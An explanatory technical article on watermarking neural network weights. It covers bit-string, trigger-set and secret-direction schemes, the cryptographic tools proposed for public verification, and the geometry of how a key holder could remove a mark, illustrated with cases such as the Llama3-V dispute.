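# Publicly verifiable watermarking of neural networks: why shared-secret schemes do not carry over directly to third-party verification

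## What a neural network watermark is and who may need to check it

A neural network watermark is a hidden signal that a model's maker builds into it to show later that another model is a copy. A neural network computes its answers by simple arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the answers become useful. Developers usually store and share the finished model as a file of these weights. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) points out that licence terms and access controls are harder to enforce for such files than for ordinary software. Anyone who has the file can run the model, train it a little further (fine-tuning) and publish the result under a new name. A watermark does not prevent this, but it gives the maker evidence afterwards.

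In most schemes, detecting the watermark requires the same secret the maker used to embed it. This works when the maker checks in private. But a court, customer or rival who wants to check would also need the secret, and anyone who knows it can usually erase the watermark.

### The Llama3-V dispute

On 29 May 2024 three developers, two of them students at Stanford University, released a model called Llama3-V and said it had cost only $500 to train. Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), they found a very similar model structure, similar code with some variables renamed, and the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), including special symbols that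 ModelBest had newly defined.

Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, so some similarity was expected. Stronger evidence was that Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, texts in ancient Chinese characters from the Warring States period that the Tsinghua team had taught its model to read. *Stanford team apologizes for copying Chinese AI model* (Zhu and Zhao, 2024) reports that the Tsinghua team spent several months scanning and annotating the characters. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist on the MiniCPM team, as saying that the data "has never been made public" and that "even the error examples are the same". The two students apologised and took down all references to Llama3-V.

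The ability to read the bamboo slips worked as an accidental watermark. An unrelated model was very unlikely to have this ability, and even less likely to make the same mistakes. Anyone with access to Llama3-V could test for it, but outsiders had to trust the MiniCPM team's claim that the data had stayed private. Once the story was public, anyone who later copied MiniCPM would also know which ability to remove through training.

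Some companies embed such evidence on purpose. After a model called "miqu-1-70b" appeared online in January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, wrote that a customer's employee had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. (Quantising a model means storing its weights as shorter numbers.)

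Without a watermark, an accuser has to rely on similarities between models, which can mislead. In January 2026 the head of PsionicAI, a Korean company, claimed that its rival Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air, citing a 96.8% similarity between certain parameters of the two. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage opened its complete training record at a session broadcast live, that its chief executive argued these parameters come out similar in almost any language model, and that the accuser apologised the next day. A watermark in the Chinese model would have allowed a much narrower test, though a negative result would not by itself have cleared Upstage, since copiers can sometimes remove watermarks.

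Comparing all the weights also fails to show reliably whether one model was derived from another. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far the parameters of various models lay from those of Meta's LLaMA2 7B and found no usable threshold for identifying its descendants. Fine-tuning can change a model's weights a little or a lot, depending on the data and the training method.

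### What a scheme consists of

The owner is the party that watermarked a model, and the suspect model is the one being tested. How the owner can test it depends on access. White-box access includes the model's parameters, while black-box access is limited to its answers, for example through a paid online service. The owner may have only black-box access because, as *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* notes, a copier may never release the weights.

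A weight watermark is embedded in a model's parameters, and checking it requires access to them (white-box access). In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), for example, the owner uses a secret key to select certain parameters, derives a string of bits from them and measures how closely it matches the owner's string. Black-box schemes mostly use a trigger set, which is a set of secret inputs for which the owner trained the model to give chosen, usually wrong, labels. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) adapts this method to another kind of classifier. It uses a secret key to generate artificial inputs unlike the normal training data, with a random label for each. The owner mixes copies of these pairs into the training data. To test a suspect model, the owner needs only the labels it gives to the trigger inputs.

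Underneath, the two kinds of scheme have the same structure. İşler, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Puppy*, define a watermarking scheme by three algorithms, which in slightly simplified notation are:

- KeyGen → k, which produces the watermark key k;
- Embed(M, k) → M′, which takes the original model M and returns a watermarked model M′ that behaves almost like it;
- Detect(S, k) → accept or reject, which tests a suspect model S, generally by comparing a score with a threshold.

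The watermark key is the secret information used to detect the watermark. It may be a trigger set with its labels, or a matrix and a string of bits, and its size ranges from a few kilobytes to tens of megabytes.

A watermark is symmetric if Embed and Detect use the same key k. Like a guard who checks a password, anyone who runs Detect must know the secret and can use it or pass it on. After a leak, the guard's employer can change the password, but the watermark's owner cannot change the mark in copies already in circulation.

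The problem predates neural network watermarks. Adelsbach, Barni and colleagues (2005) described it for images, music and video in *First Summary Report on Asymmetric Watermarking*. They observed that a protocol designer may consider a symmetric system "secure as long as there is no need to verify the watermark". If the owner marked several works with one key, disclosing it in a dispute over one of them also puts the others at risk. They surveyed asymmetric watermarking as a remedy, in which detection uses a different key from embedding. Ideally, the detection key would let someone find the mark without helping them remove it, but they found such schemes difficult to engineer.

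### Owner, holder and verifier

Besides the owner, a dispute involves a holder and a verifier. The holder has the suspected model and may be a thief, a customer who bought a stolen copy in good faith, or a developer who copied nothing. The verifier is the party that must be convinced, such as a judge, an online marketplace, a journalist, or a government programme that requires participants to build their models from scratch, like the Korean one Upstage had entered.

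The holder, the owner and the verifier can each cheat. A dishonest holder wants to remove the watermark and keep using the model, and may try to learn the key from the check. If the verifier has only black-box access, the holder can also tamper with the model's answers. A dishonest owner may make a false claim by convincing a verifier that they own a model they did not make. They can do this through piracy, which means adding a second watermark to someone else's model. A dishonest verifier can leak the key, copy the suspect model or announce a false result.

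Security arguments usually cover only part of this list. İşler and colleagues, for instance, consider a holder who tries to obtain the key and a third party who helps with the check and falsifies its result, but they assume an honest owner in their main analysis. This assumption suits a marketplace where buyers want to know whose product they have, but it suits a contested ownership claim less well because the owner's honesty is then in question.

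### Three arrangements for checking

The simplest arrangement is a trusted judge who sees the key. In *iSeal* (2025), a scheme for language models, a registration authority keeps the owner's secret encoder, and only the owner and the judge may use it. The judge sends encoded text to the suspect model and measures how closely the answers match the original text. If the same owner later accuses someone else, the judge uses a different text, so that copiers gain less by pooling what they have learned. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) similarly gives an authorised auditor the trigger inputs, their labels and a digital signature for each. Both schemes use private verification, in which a party trusted to keep the key secret checks for the watermark and everyone else has to trust that party's result.

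An owner can let anyone query a detector while keeping the key on a server. People submit models or texts, and the server returns a verdict or a score. But users cannot tell whether the server ran the real test, and they have to hand over the material they want checked. *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) raises both objections to such services for watermarks in generated text. It also considers publishing the detection rule so that people can run it themselves, but warns that a public rule may show outsiders how to produce text that passes, in which case a positive result would no longer prove where the text came from.

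Public verification in the full sense requires more than either arrangement. Untrusted parties must be able to take part in the check repeatedly without gaining the means to remove or forge the watermark. No one should have to trust another party with the key or accept the result without proof. Usage varies, however, and some schemes called publicly verifiable meet only part of this definition.

### What a good watermark has to do

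However it is checked, a watermark should leave the model about as accurate as the original, since few owners would accept a worse product for the sake of evidence. It should also survive attempts to change the model so that detection fails. Such removal counts as successful only if the model stays useful, because a copier can always erase a watermark by wrecking the model.

False positives, where detection accepts a model unrelated to the owner's, should be very rare. If the trigger labels are random, the owner can calculate the risk. With ten possible labels and twenty triggers, an unrelated model will match the labels of two triggers on average, and the chance that it matches ten or more is about seven in a million.

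This calculation holds only if the owner fixed the trigger set without looking at the suspect model. Otherwise, a cheat can give someone else's model twenty unusual inputs, record its answers and present them as secret labels, and the match will be perfect. A watermark must therefore resist false claims as well as have a low false positive rate. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* addresses this by computing the owner's bit string from the secret key with a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A cheat who reads a string out of a model then has no practical way to find a key that produces it.

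Public verification must also be repeatable. İşler and colleagues want a holder to be able to run the check any number of times, without the owner's involvement or a powerful computer. They also want only the owner to know the key, and only the holder to learn anything about the model under test.

### The cryptographic tools

Proposals for public verification mostly combine a few standard tools.

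A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The owner can later reveal the secret but cannot substitute a different one. In *PVMark* (2025), a scheme for language models, the owner publishes a commitment to the watermark key before embedding the watermark. This prevents the owner from inventing a convenient key once a dispute has begun. A commitment published after the suspect model appears is much weaker evidence.

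The signer of a digital message attaches a signature made with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to produce a new one. Fu and colleagues have the issuer of a watermark sign a short record for a public registry, so that nobody else can enter a claim after seeing a marked text. A signature shows who made a statement but not whether the statement is true, so a false ownership claim can carry a valid signature.

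A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a watermark, the statement might be "I know a key that matches this commitment, and detection with that key accepts this model." *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a system in which the owner supplies the secret trigger as a private input and anyone can check the resulting proof with a public key. Adelsbach and colleagues contrast the zero-knowledge approach with asymmetric watermarking, which redesigns the detector. Zero-knowledge methods keep an ordinary detector and add a proof of its result, which doesn't change how hard the watermark is to remove.

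Secure two-party computation lets two parties who distrust each other compute a result from their private inputs and learn only that result. Here the inputs are the watermark key and the suspect model. In the best-known method, Yao's garbled circuits, the parties write the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. One party assigns two random codes to every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate so that the codes for its inputs unlock only the code for the correct output. The other party obtains the codes for its own input through a procedure that hides that input from the first party, then evaluates the circuit gate by gate. A related tool, secret sharing, splits a secret into pieces so that people holding enough of them can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

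Trusted hardware does the same job with a protected area inside a processor that other programs on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. The processor can also send a remote user cryptographic evidence, called attestation, that it is genuine and is running the expected code. Intel SGX and ARM TrustZone are examples. Trusted hardware is usually much faster than two-party computation, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

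### Three obstacles

The most direct obstacle is that proving ownership publicly reveals the secret. According to İşler and colleagues, it is commonly accepted that an owner can do this only once with a symmetric watermark. A certificate authority can vouch for the key, but the key still becomes public. An owner can also embed several watermarks and reveal one per dispute, but this works only until they run out, and only if the watermarks do not interfere with one another.

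Removing a watermark is a different problem, because an attacker may not need the key. Further training or other changes to the weights may weaken a watermark the attacker has never located, and hiding the key more carefully does not prevent this.

Repeated verification can undermine a scheme even if the key stays hidden and the watermark is hard to remove without feedback from the detector, because every verdict reveals something about the detector. Someone who holds the model and can request unlimited checks can alter it slightly, submit it, see whether the score fell, and keep the changes that lowered it. Zero-knowledge proofs, two-party computation and trusted hardware do not by themselves prevent this, because they hide how the detector reached its verdict but still reveal the verdict.

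## How a shared secret is embedded in a network and read back

A large neural network usually has many more parameters than its task requires, so training can produce many different sets of weights that perform about equally well. To watermark the network, the owner steers training towards a set that also carries a secret signal, with little or no loss of accuracy. The signal may lie in the signs of certain weighted sums, in the model's answers to secret inputs, or in the direction of the weights treated as a single long vector.

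### A bit string in the weights

The oldest of these designs comes from *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, who believed they were the first to watermark a deep neural network, wrote a string of bits into the weights of one layer. The owner chooses a bit string b and a secret matrix X with one row for each bit and one column for each marked weight. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each marked weight by the matching number in that bit's row and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

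Suppose a layer had only four weights, w = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2), and X had the rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The owner would compute:

- row 1: 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the bit is 1;
- row 2: 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the bit is 1.

If the owner's string is b = (1, 1), both bits match, so the bit error rate (the share of the owner's bits that come out wrong) is zero. An unrelated model matches each bit about half the time, so its bit error rate should be near 0.5. Uchida and colleagues measured 0.531 on a network without the watermark.

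To embed the string, the owner changes what training tries to minimise. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors on its training data. The owner adds a second term:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ · E_R(w)

Here E₀ is the ordinary loss, E_R measures how far the weights are from carrying the string, and λ sets the balance between them. To compute E_R, the owner first turns each row's sum sⱼ into a number between 0 and 1, yⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sⱼ)). Large positive sums give values near 1 and large negative sums give values near 0. Then

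E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

which is small when every yⱼ is close to the owner's bit bⱼ. This is the standard loss for training a simple yes-or-no classifier, with the roles reversed. Such a classifier learns its multipliers from fixed data, whereas here the multipliers in X stay fixed and training changes the weights they multiply.

Differentiating E_R shows what the extra term does to each weight. In one training step it changes weight i by

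η · Σⱼ (bⱼ − yⱼ) · Xⱼᵢ

where η is the step size, with λ included. Suppose the four weights start at (−0.1, 0.1, −0.2, −0.2). The two sums are −0.4 and −0.2, so both bits read 0, and the values of y are about 0.40 and 0.45. The owner wants two ones, which leaves gaps of 0.60 and 0.55. Both rows of X have a 1 in the first and third columns, so both push those weights up. With a step size of 0.35, each rises by 0.35 × (0.60 + 0.55), or about 0.40. In the second and fourth columns the rows have opposite signs, and the pushes almost cancel: 0.35 × (0.60 − 0.55) is about 0.02. Rounded to one decimal place, the new weights are (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2), which carry the string (1, 1).

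Uchida and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The layer they marked had 36,864 weights, arranged in 64 filters (blocks of weights that scan the image). Someone who copied the model could reorder the filters and adjust the next layer to match without changing the model's answers. Uchida and colleagues averaged the weights over the 64 filters so that the order would not matter. This left 576 numbers in which to embed a 256-bit watermark. The test error was 7.97% with the watermark and 8.04% without it, a difference of seven pictures in the test set of 10,000.

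They drew the entries of X at random from a normal distribution, which spreads each bit over all 576 averages. Two simpler matrices worked less well. When each row contained a single 1, so that each bit depended on one average, many of the layer's weights grew unusually large and the test error rose to 8.21%. Storing each bit in the difference between two averages raised the error to 8.37%. Both matrices also changed the distribution of the weights enough that someone inspecting the model might notice a watermark, while the random matrix did not.

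Editing a finished model to add the watermark, as one does with images, damaged the classifier. An edit strong enough to write all 256 bits raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%, and a weaker one left about a third of the bits wrong. Embedding the watermark through training works better because training keeps correcting the model's performance as the watermark is added.

The string also has to be short enough for the layer, because each bit places a condition on the weights, and the conditions can conflict if there are more bits than weights. When Uchida and colleagues put 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 averaged weights, the test error was 8.93%, compared with 7.98% for 256 bits in the same layer. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) kept the same extra loss and the same rule for reading the bits.

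To check this watermark, a verifier needs:

- the weights of the suspect model;
- the matrix X and the string b;
- the position of the marked layer and the rule for averaging its weights;
- the highest bit error rate that still counts as a match.

In the 256-bit experiment, X had 147,456 entries. An owner could generate them from a short random seed and hand over only the seed, but the verifier could then rebuild the whole matrix. Keeping b secret adds little protection. Uchida and colleagues set b to 256 ones in their experiments, so X was the only secret. A verifier who has X and b has everything in the embedding formula and can use it to push the weights the other way.

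### Secret inputs with chosen labels

An owner who can only send queries to the suspect model cannot read a watermark stored in its weights. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the watermark in the model's answers instead. Their watermark key was a trigger set of 100 abstract images, each labelled with a randomly chosen class. One image was labelled "automobile" although nothing in it suggests a car, so a model can learn the label only by memorising it. Security researchers call this a backdoor and usually treat it as an attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave on inputs that only they know.

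Training processes the data in small batches. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to each batch. For CIFAR-10, each batch held 100 ordinary pictures. At that rate, each trigger appears in training about ten times as often as each ordinary picture. They also tried four and eight triggers per batch, but two gave the best results. They trained some models with the triggers from the start, and others first on the ordinary task alone and then with the triggers included.

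They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. In the results below, test accuracy is the share of ordinary test images the model classifies correctly, and trigger accuracy is the share of triggers that receive the owner's label.

| Data | Model | Test accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No watermark | 93.42% | 7% |
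| CIFAR-10 | Triggers from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triggers added later | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | No watermark | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Triggers from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Triggers added later | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | No watermark | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Triggers from the start | 66.51% | 100% |

The watermark changed test accuracy by less than half a percentage point in every case. On CIFAR-10 the watermarked models did slightly better than the original, which suggests that the differences are mostly chance variation between training runs. The models without a watermark matched 7, 1 and 0 of the 100 random labels, close to the 10, 1 and 0.1 that guessing would give on average.

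Detection is simple to state. Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, write it as

watermark accuracy = (triggers that receive the owner's label) / (triggers sent)

and accept the suspect model if this exceeds a threshold close to 1. The owner can send only part of the trigger set and hold back the rest for later.

Before counting the matching answers, the Detect procedure of Adi and colleagues also checks that the owner's labels are wrong, since any good model would give correct labels, such as "dog" for a picture of a dog. It then checks that the triggers and labels match the owner's earlier commitments. It accepts if the model gives the owner's label for all but a small fraction ε of the triggers.

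A verifier who runs this procedure needs:

- the trigger images and their labels;
- the published commitments, and the random strings that open them;
- the permitted fraction of errors, ε;
- a way to send inputs to the suspect model and see its answers.

The verifier does not need the model's weights, but opening the commitments reveals the whole trigger set. Anyone who has the trigger set can retrain the model to give different answers to those inputs.

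In a black-box check, the queries pass through the holder's own service, so the holder sees the trigger images but not the labels that go with them. Many kinds of trigger are easy to spot. Namba and Sakuma list photographs with an added logo, images from an unrelated task, random noise, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. A holder who recognises such a query can clean the image before passing it to the model. Namba and Sakuma therefore proposed using ordinary, unaltered training images with false labels. The owner never sends the label, so the query looks like any other.

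### How many triggers rule out a lucky match

An unrelated model will match a few triggers by luck, so the owner needs enough of them to make an accidental pass practically impossible. Let |T| be the number of triggers and |L| the number of classes. If the owner draws each label at random, an unrelated model matches it with probability 1/|L|, whatever answer the model gives. The owner can rely on this even if the model puts most abstract images in the same class, because the randomness is in the labels. On average, then, an unrelated model matches |T|/|L| triggers. To pass, it has to match at least (1 − ε)|T|, which exceeds the average by

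t = (1 − ε − 1/|L|) · |T|

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an excess. For a sum of |T| independent quantities, each 0 or 1, it states that the probability of exceeding the average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/|T|). Scott and Zimmer (2014), in *Hoeffding’s Inequality*, a set of lecture notes, give a proof. Substituting t gives

probability of a lucky match ≤ exp(−2 · |T| · (1 − ε − 1/|L|)²)

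Suppose the owner wants this to be at most 2⁻ⁿ, where a larger n means a stricter standard. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of triggers required:

|T| ≥ n · ln 2 / (2 · (1 − ε − 1/|L|)²)

For n = 80, the probability is less than one in a trillion trillion. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the expression in brackets is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the formula gives 55.45 / 1.28 = 43.3, so 44 triggers are enough. With the 100 triggers that Adi and colleagues used, the bound falls below 2⁻¹⁸⁴.

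Adi and colleagues also start from Hoeffding's inequality, but their paper prints a different result, |T| > n · ln 2 / (1/|L| + ε − 1). For the same values the denominator is −0.8, so the formula requires more than −69 triggers, which any trigger set satisfies. This appears to be a slip. Reversing the sign would give 70 triggers, which is safe in this case, but would not be correct in general because the inequality squares the bracketed term. The slip does not affect their experiments, which use 100 triggers, more than either figure.

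The formula overestimates the number of triggers needed because Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any probability of success, is loose when that probability is small. An exact binomial calculation shows that 31 triggers would meet the same standard.

More triggers are needed when guessing is easier or the owner tolerates more errors. By the formula, a two-class classifier needs 174 triggers if ε stays at 0.1. A ten-class model also needs 174 if the owner accepts suspects that match only half the labels, perhaps because further training has damaged the watermark. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, 35 triggers are enough.

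A standard as strict as 2⁻⁸⁰ is useful even in a dispute over one model, because it keeps a lucky match unlikely after many attempts. Someone who prepares a billion trigger sets and tries them all on the same model multiplies the chance of a lucky match by at most a billion, which leaves it below one in a thousand trillion.

The same reasoning applies to the weight watermark. If the owner draws X at random without looking at the suspect model, each row is as likely to give a positive sum as a negative one, so each bit is a fair coin toss. For 256 bits with up to 10% errors allowed, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an accidental match below 10⁻³⁵. As with a trigger set, this bound does not apply if the claimant chose X and b after seeing the model's weights.

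### A secret direction in weight space

An owner can embed one signal that runs through all the marked weights, instead of many separate bits. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) does this for models that several organisations train together without sharing their data. The watermark key is a vector τ of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, one for each marked weight. One can picture the marked weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and τ as a direction in that space.

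After each round of training, the participants' combined update includes a small multiple of τ. The multiple depends on how much the weights have recently been changing, since a fixed amount could overwhelm the training in some rounds and be negligible in others. Over many rounds these additions accumulate, shifting the final weights slightly in the direction of τ.

To detect this lean, the verifier computes the cosine of the angle between the suspect model's weights θ and the secret direction:

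cos(θ, τ) = (θ₁τ₁ + θ₂τ₂ + …) / (length of θ × length of τ)

The numerator is the same kind of weighted sum that Uchida and colleagues use to read a bit. Dividing by the two lengths removes the effect of scale, so multiplying all the weights by ten would not change the result. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

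How large a cosine must be to stand out from chance depends on the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, the cosines of random directions typically vary by about 1/√d either side of zero. For the four weights from before, (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2), and the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 0.4 and the lengths are about 0.424 and 2, so the cosine is about 0.47. This is unremarkable in four dimensions, where the typical variation is 0.5. With thousands of weights, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the model's weights, so even a small cosine stands out.

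Bakr and colleagues measured this variation directly. For each of three image collections they trained five networks without the watermark and compared each one with 2,000 random vectors. On CIFAR-10 the cosines had a mean μ of about zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.0101, and their distribution closely followed a normal curve. The test converts the suspect model's cosine into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the mean:

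z = (cos(θ, τ) − μ) / σ

A model counts as watermarked if z is at least 4, which happens by chance about 3.2 times in 100,000 under a normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, this threshold corresponds to a cosine of about 0.04, or an angle of 87.7 degrees instead of 90.

The test probably compared only some of the network's weights. The measured standard deviation of 0.0101 is what one would expect in about 9,800 dimensions, but ResNet-18, the type of network used in these experiments, has roughly 11 million parameters. If the test had covered all of them, a far smaller cosine would have been enough to reach z = 4.

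The loss in accuracy depends on how strongly the owner embeds the watermark. With 32 participants and the weakest setting tested, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.93%, compared with 88.08% without a watermark, a difference well within the variation between training runs. At four times that strength, accuracy fell to 86.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.33% to 58.80% on CIFAR-100. Stronger settings gave higher z-scores, so an owner can trade some accuracy for a clearer signal.

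A false positive rate of 3.2 in 100,000 is good enough for testing one suspect model, but it is far weaker than the 2⁻⁸⁰ standard used for the trigger set. An owner who scanned 100,000 unrelated models would expect about three false alarms. The rate also comes from the fitted curve rather than from counting. In a sample of 10,000 cosines, the expected number above the threshold is only 0.3, too few to estimate reliably how often such values occur. To reach 2⁻⁸⁰, the owner would have to raise the threshold to a z-score of about 10.2 and rely on the normal curve even further beyond the data.

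False claims are a greater concern than accidental matches. About one random direction in 32,000 passes the test on any given model, so a cheat with access to the weights could find one quickly by trial and error. An even easier method would be to present the model's own weights as the secret direction, which gives a cosine of exactly 1. Bakr and colleagues provide for a commitment to τ before training starts, which rules out choosing a direction to fit a known model. With a threshold of 4, however, someone who published 32,000 commitments in advance could expect one to match a model released later. A verifier would need to limit the number of commitments per claimant or set a higher threshold.

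To check this watermark directly, a verifier needs the marked weights of the suspect model, the vector τ, the values of μ and σ, and the threshold. Bakr and colleagues avoid handing over τ by secret-sharing it among the participants, who can compute the score together without reassembling it. A verifier who runs the test alone holds τ and therefore knows the direction in which the owner pushed the weights.

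## Mathematical analysis: why a detection key also allows removal

A verifier who holds a symmetric watermark's key knows what the detector measures, and therefore which changes to the model would lower the detection score fastest. If the detector computes a weighted sum, the verifier can use simple geometry to calculate the exact size of the smallest change that defeats it. From 1997, researchers working on video, images and music tried to avoid this problem with asymmetric watermarks, which use different keys for embedding and detection.

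### Subtracting a known signal from a video

Hartung and Girod, in *Digital Watermarking of MPEG-2 Coded Video in the Bitstream Domain*, described a watermark for compressed video that the owner can read without the original recording. It belongs to a family of methods called spread spectrum, which spread each hidden bit thinly over many numbers. Adelsbach and colleagues explain the version for uncompressed video. The owner writes the message as a series of bits a, each 1 or −1, and repeats every bit m times to get a long sequence b. The watermark key is an equally long sequence p of random 1s and −1s. The owner then changes each number vᵢ in the video, such as the brightness of a pixel, to

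v′ᵢ = vᵢ + α · bᵢ · pᵢ

where α is too small for viewers to notice. To read a bit, the detector multiplies each of its m values by the matching pᵢ and adds up the results. Since pᵢ · pᵢ = 1, the watermark contributes α · m · a to the total. The picture itself contributes little, because its values have nothing to do with p. The sign of the total gives the bit.

If four pixels have brightness 100, 102, 101 and 99, the key is (1, −1, 1, −1), α = 2 and the bit is 1, then the marked pixels are 102, 100, 103 and 97. Anyone with the key can compute the detector's total, 102 − 100 + 103 − 97 = 8. Its sign gives the bit, and dividing its size by four gives α. They can then subtract every term the owner added, which restores 100, 102, 101 and 99. In a real video, the original pixels' contribution to the total does not cancel exactly as it does here, but someone with the key can still estimate α closely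 by averaging over many bits.

An attacker can sometimes do this without being told the key. Furon and Duhamel (2001), in *Introduction aux méthodes de tatouage asymétriques*, considered copy protection for DVDs, where every film carries the same watermark w. Averaging many marked films cancels the pictures and leaves an estimate ŵ of the watermark. The attacker then removes it from any marked signal r with

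r′ = r − (r · ŵ / |ŵ|²) ŵ

which takes out the part of r that lies along ŵ. According to Furon and Duhamel, Scott Craver and Julien Stern used this approach to break one of the watermarks proposed by the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a project to protect digital music. Nothing in the formula depends on r being a film, and it works equally well on a list of weights.

### The shortest way to change a bit in a network

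To remove the watermark from a copied network, the copier only has to change the weights until the detector no longer reads the mark. The copier does not need an unmarked original, which usually cannot be recovered and may not exist, because the owner embedded the mark during training.

In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, the detector reads a bit from the sign of the sum x · w, where x is that bit's row of the secret matrix and w is the list of marked weights. A change δ to the weights changes the sum by x · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never larger than |x| · |δ|, and it reaches that size only if δ points along x. The shortest change that shifts the sum by Δ is therefore

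δ = (Δ / |x|²) · x, with length |Δ| / |x|

In the toy example from the previous section, the weights were (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2) and the row (1, 1, 1, 1) gave a sum of 0.4. Moving this sum to −0.1 requires Δ = −0.5. The row has Euclidean length 2, so the shortest change subtracts 0.125 from each weight and has length 0.25. The new weights, (0.175, −0.025, 0.075, −0.325), add up to −0.1, so the bit now reads 0. The other bit's sum stays at 0.6 because the two rows are orthogonal.

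Someone who knows only that a watermark exists might change the weights at random. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with x, so a random change of length L shifts the sum by about L · |x| / √d. To shift it by Δ, L has to be about √d · |Δ| / |x|, which is √d times the shortest change. Half of all random directions shift the sum in the wrong direction. The factor √d is 2 for the four toy weights, 24 for the 576 averaged weights that Uchida and colleagues marked, and about 3,300 for a network with 11 million marked weights.

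A copier may also have partial knowledge of the key. If the copier knows a direction whose cosine with x is ρ, a change along that direction must be 1/ρ times as long as the shortest change that removes the watermark. A direction with ρ = 0.5 is far from the true key but only doubles the length. Because an attacker doesn't need the exact key, Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, measure a scheme's security by the probability of guessing a key equivalent to the original.

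These results are exact, although the √d result is exact only on average. They do not measure the effect on accuracy, because a network may tolerate a large change to its weights in one direction but fail after a small change in another. The √d figure is also not a minimum for attackers without the key, because further training does not move the weights at random.

Removing a whole string also requires flipping more than one bit. In the toy example, flipping both bits takes a change of length 0.43, slightly longer than the weight vector itself, because the four weights encode two bits. In practice, the copier can flip far fewer than all the bits. If a verifier tolerates errors in 10% of 256 bits, 26 wrong bits make detection fail, and the copier can choose the ones that require the smallest changes to the weights.

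The experiments of Uchida and colleagues suggest how to do this with little damage, since their classifier lost no accuracy when they embedded a 256-bit string through training. A copier who has the matrix X can use the same training method with a different string in place of the owner's. The extra loss then pushes the weights towards the new string while the ordinary loss preserves accuracy. The evidence is indirect, since Uchida and colleagues had all the training data and a copier may have much less.

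### The same calculation for a secret direction

For the cosine watermark of Bakr and colleagues, the shortest route is to subtract the part of the weights θ that lies along the secret direction τ:

θ′ = θ − (θ · τ / |τ|²) τ

This is Furon and Duhamel's formula, applied to weights instead of film. The new weights are at right angles to τ, so their cosine with it is 0. The change has length cos(θ, τ) · |θ|. On CIFAR-10, a model at the detection threshold of z = 4 has a cosine of about 0.04, so removing its mark completely moves the weights by about 4% of their length.

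Removing a stronger watermark requires a larger change to the weights. At z = 20 the cosine is 0.202, and a complete removal moves the weights by 20% of their length. A change of 16% would bring the score just below 4. Random noise is again much less efficient, although the factor is no longer √d, because noise also lowers the cosine by making the weight vector longer. To reduce z from 20 to 4, the noise would have to be almost five times as long as the original weights, which would almost certainly destroy the model.

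Experiments are needed to determine whether a model stays accurate after a 4% or 16% change along τ. Bakr and colleagues warn that any participant who held the whole key could potentially remove the watermark, but the attackers in their tests never had τ. At best, these attackers estimated a direction from copies of the model saved during training.

Marking several models with the same τ makes that estimate easier, as with Furon and Duhamel's films. Suppose a copier obtains ten models that have the same structure but are otherwise unrelated, each with a cosine of 0.2 with τ. When the copier averages them, the parts that differ largely cancel, and the result has a cosine of about 0.54 with τ. By the 1/ρ rule, the copier then needs a change less than twice as long as someone with the exact key would.

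### Known triggers

With a trigger set, no formula gives the shortest change to the weights, because the model's answers depend on them in a complicated way. But a copier who has the key knows exactly which answers to alter. If the verifier accepts a model that matches at least 90 of 100 triggers, the copier has to change 11 answers.

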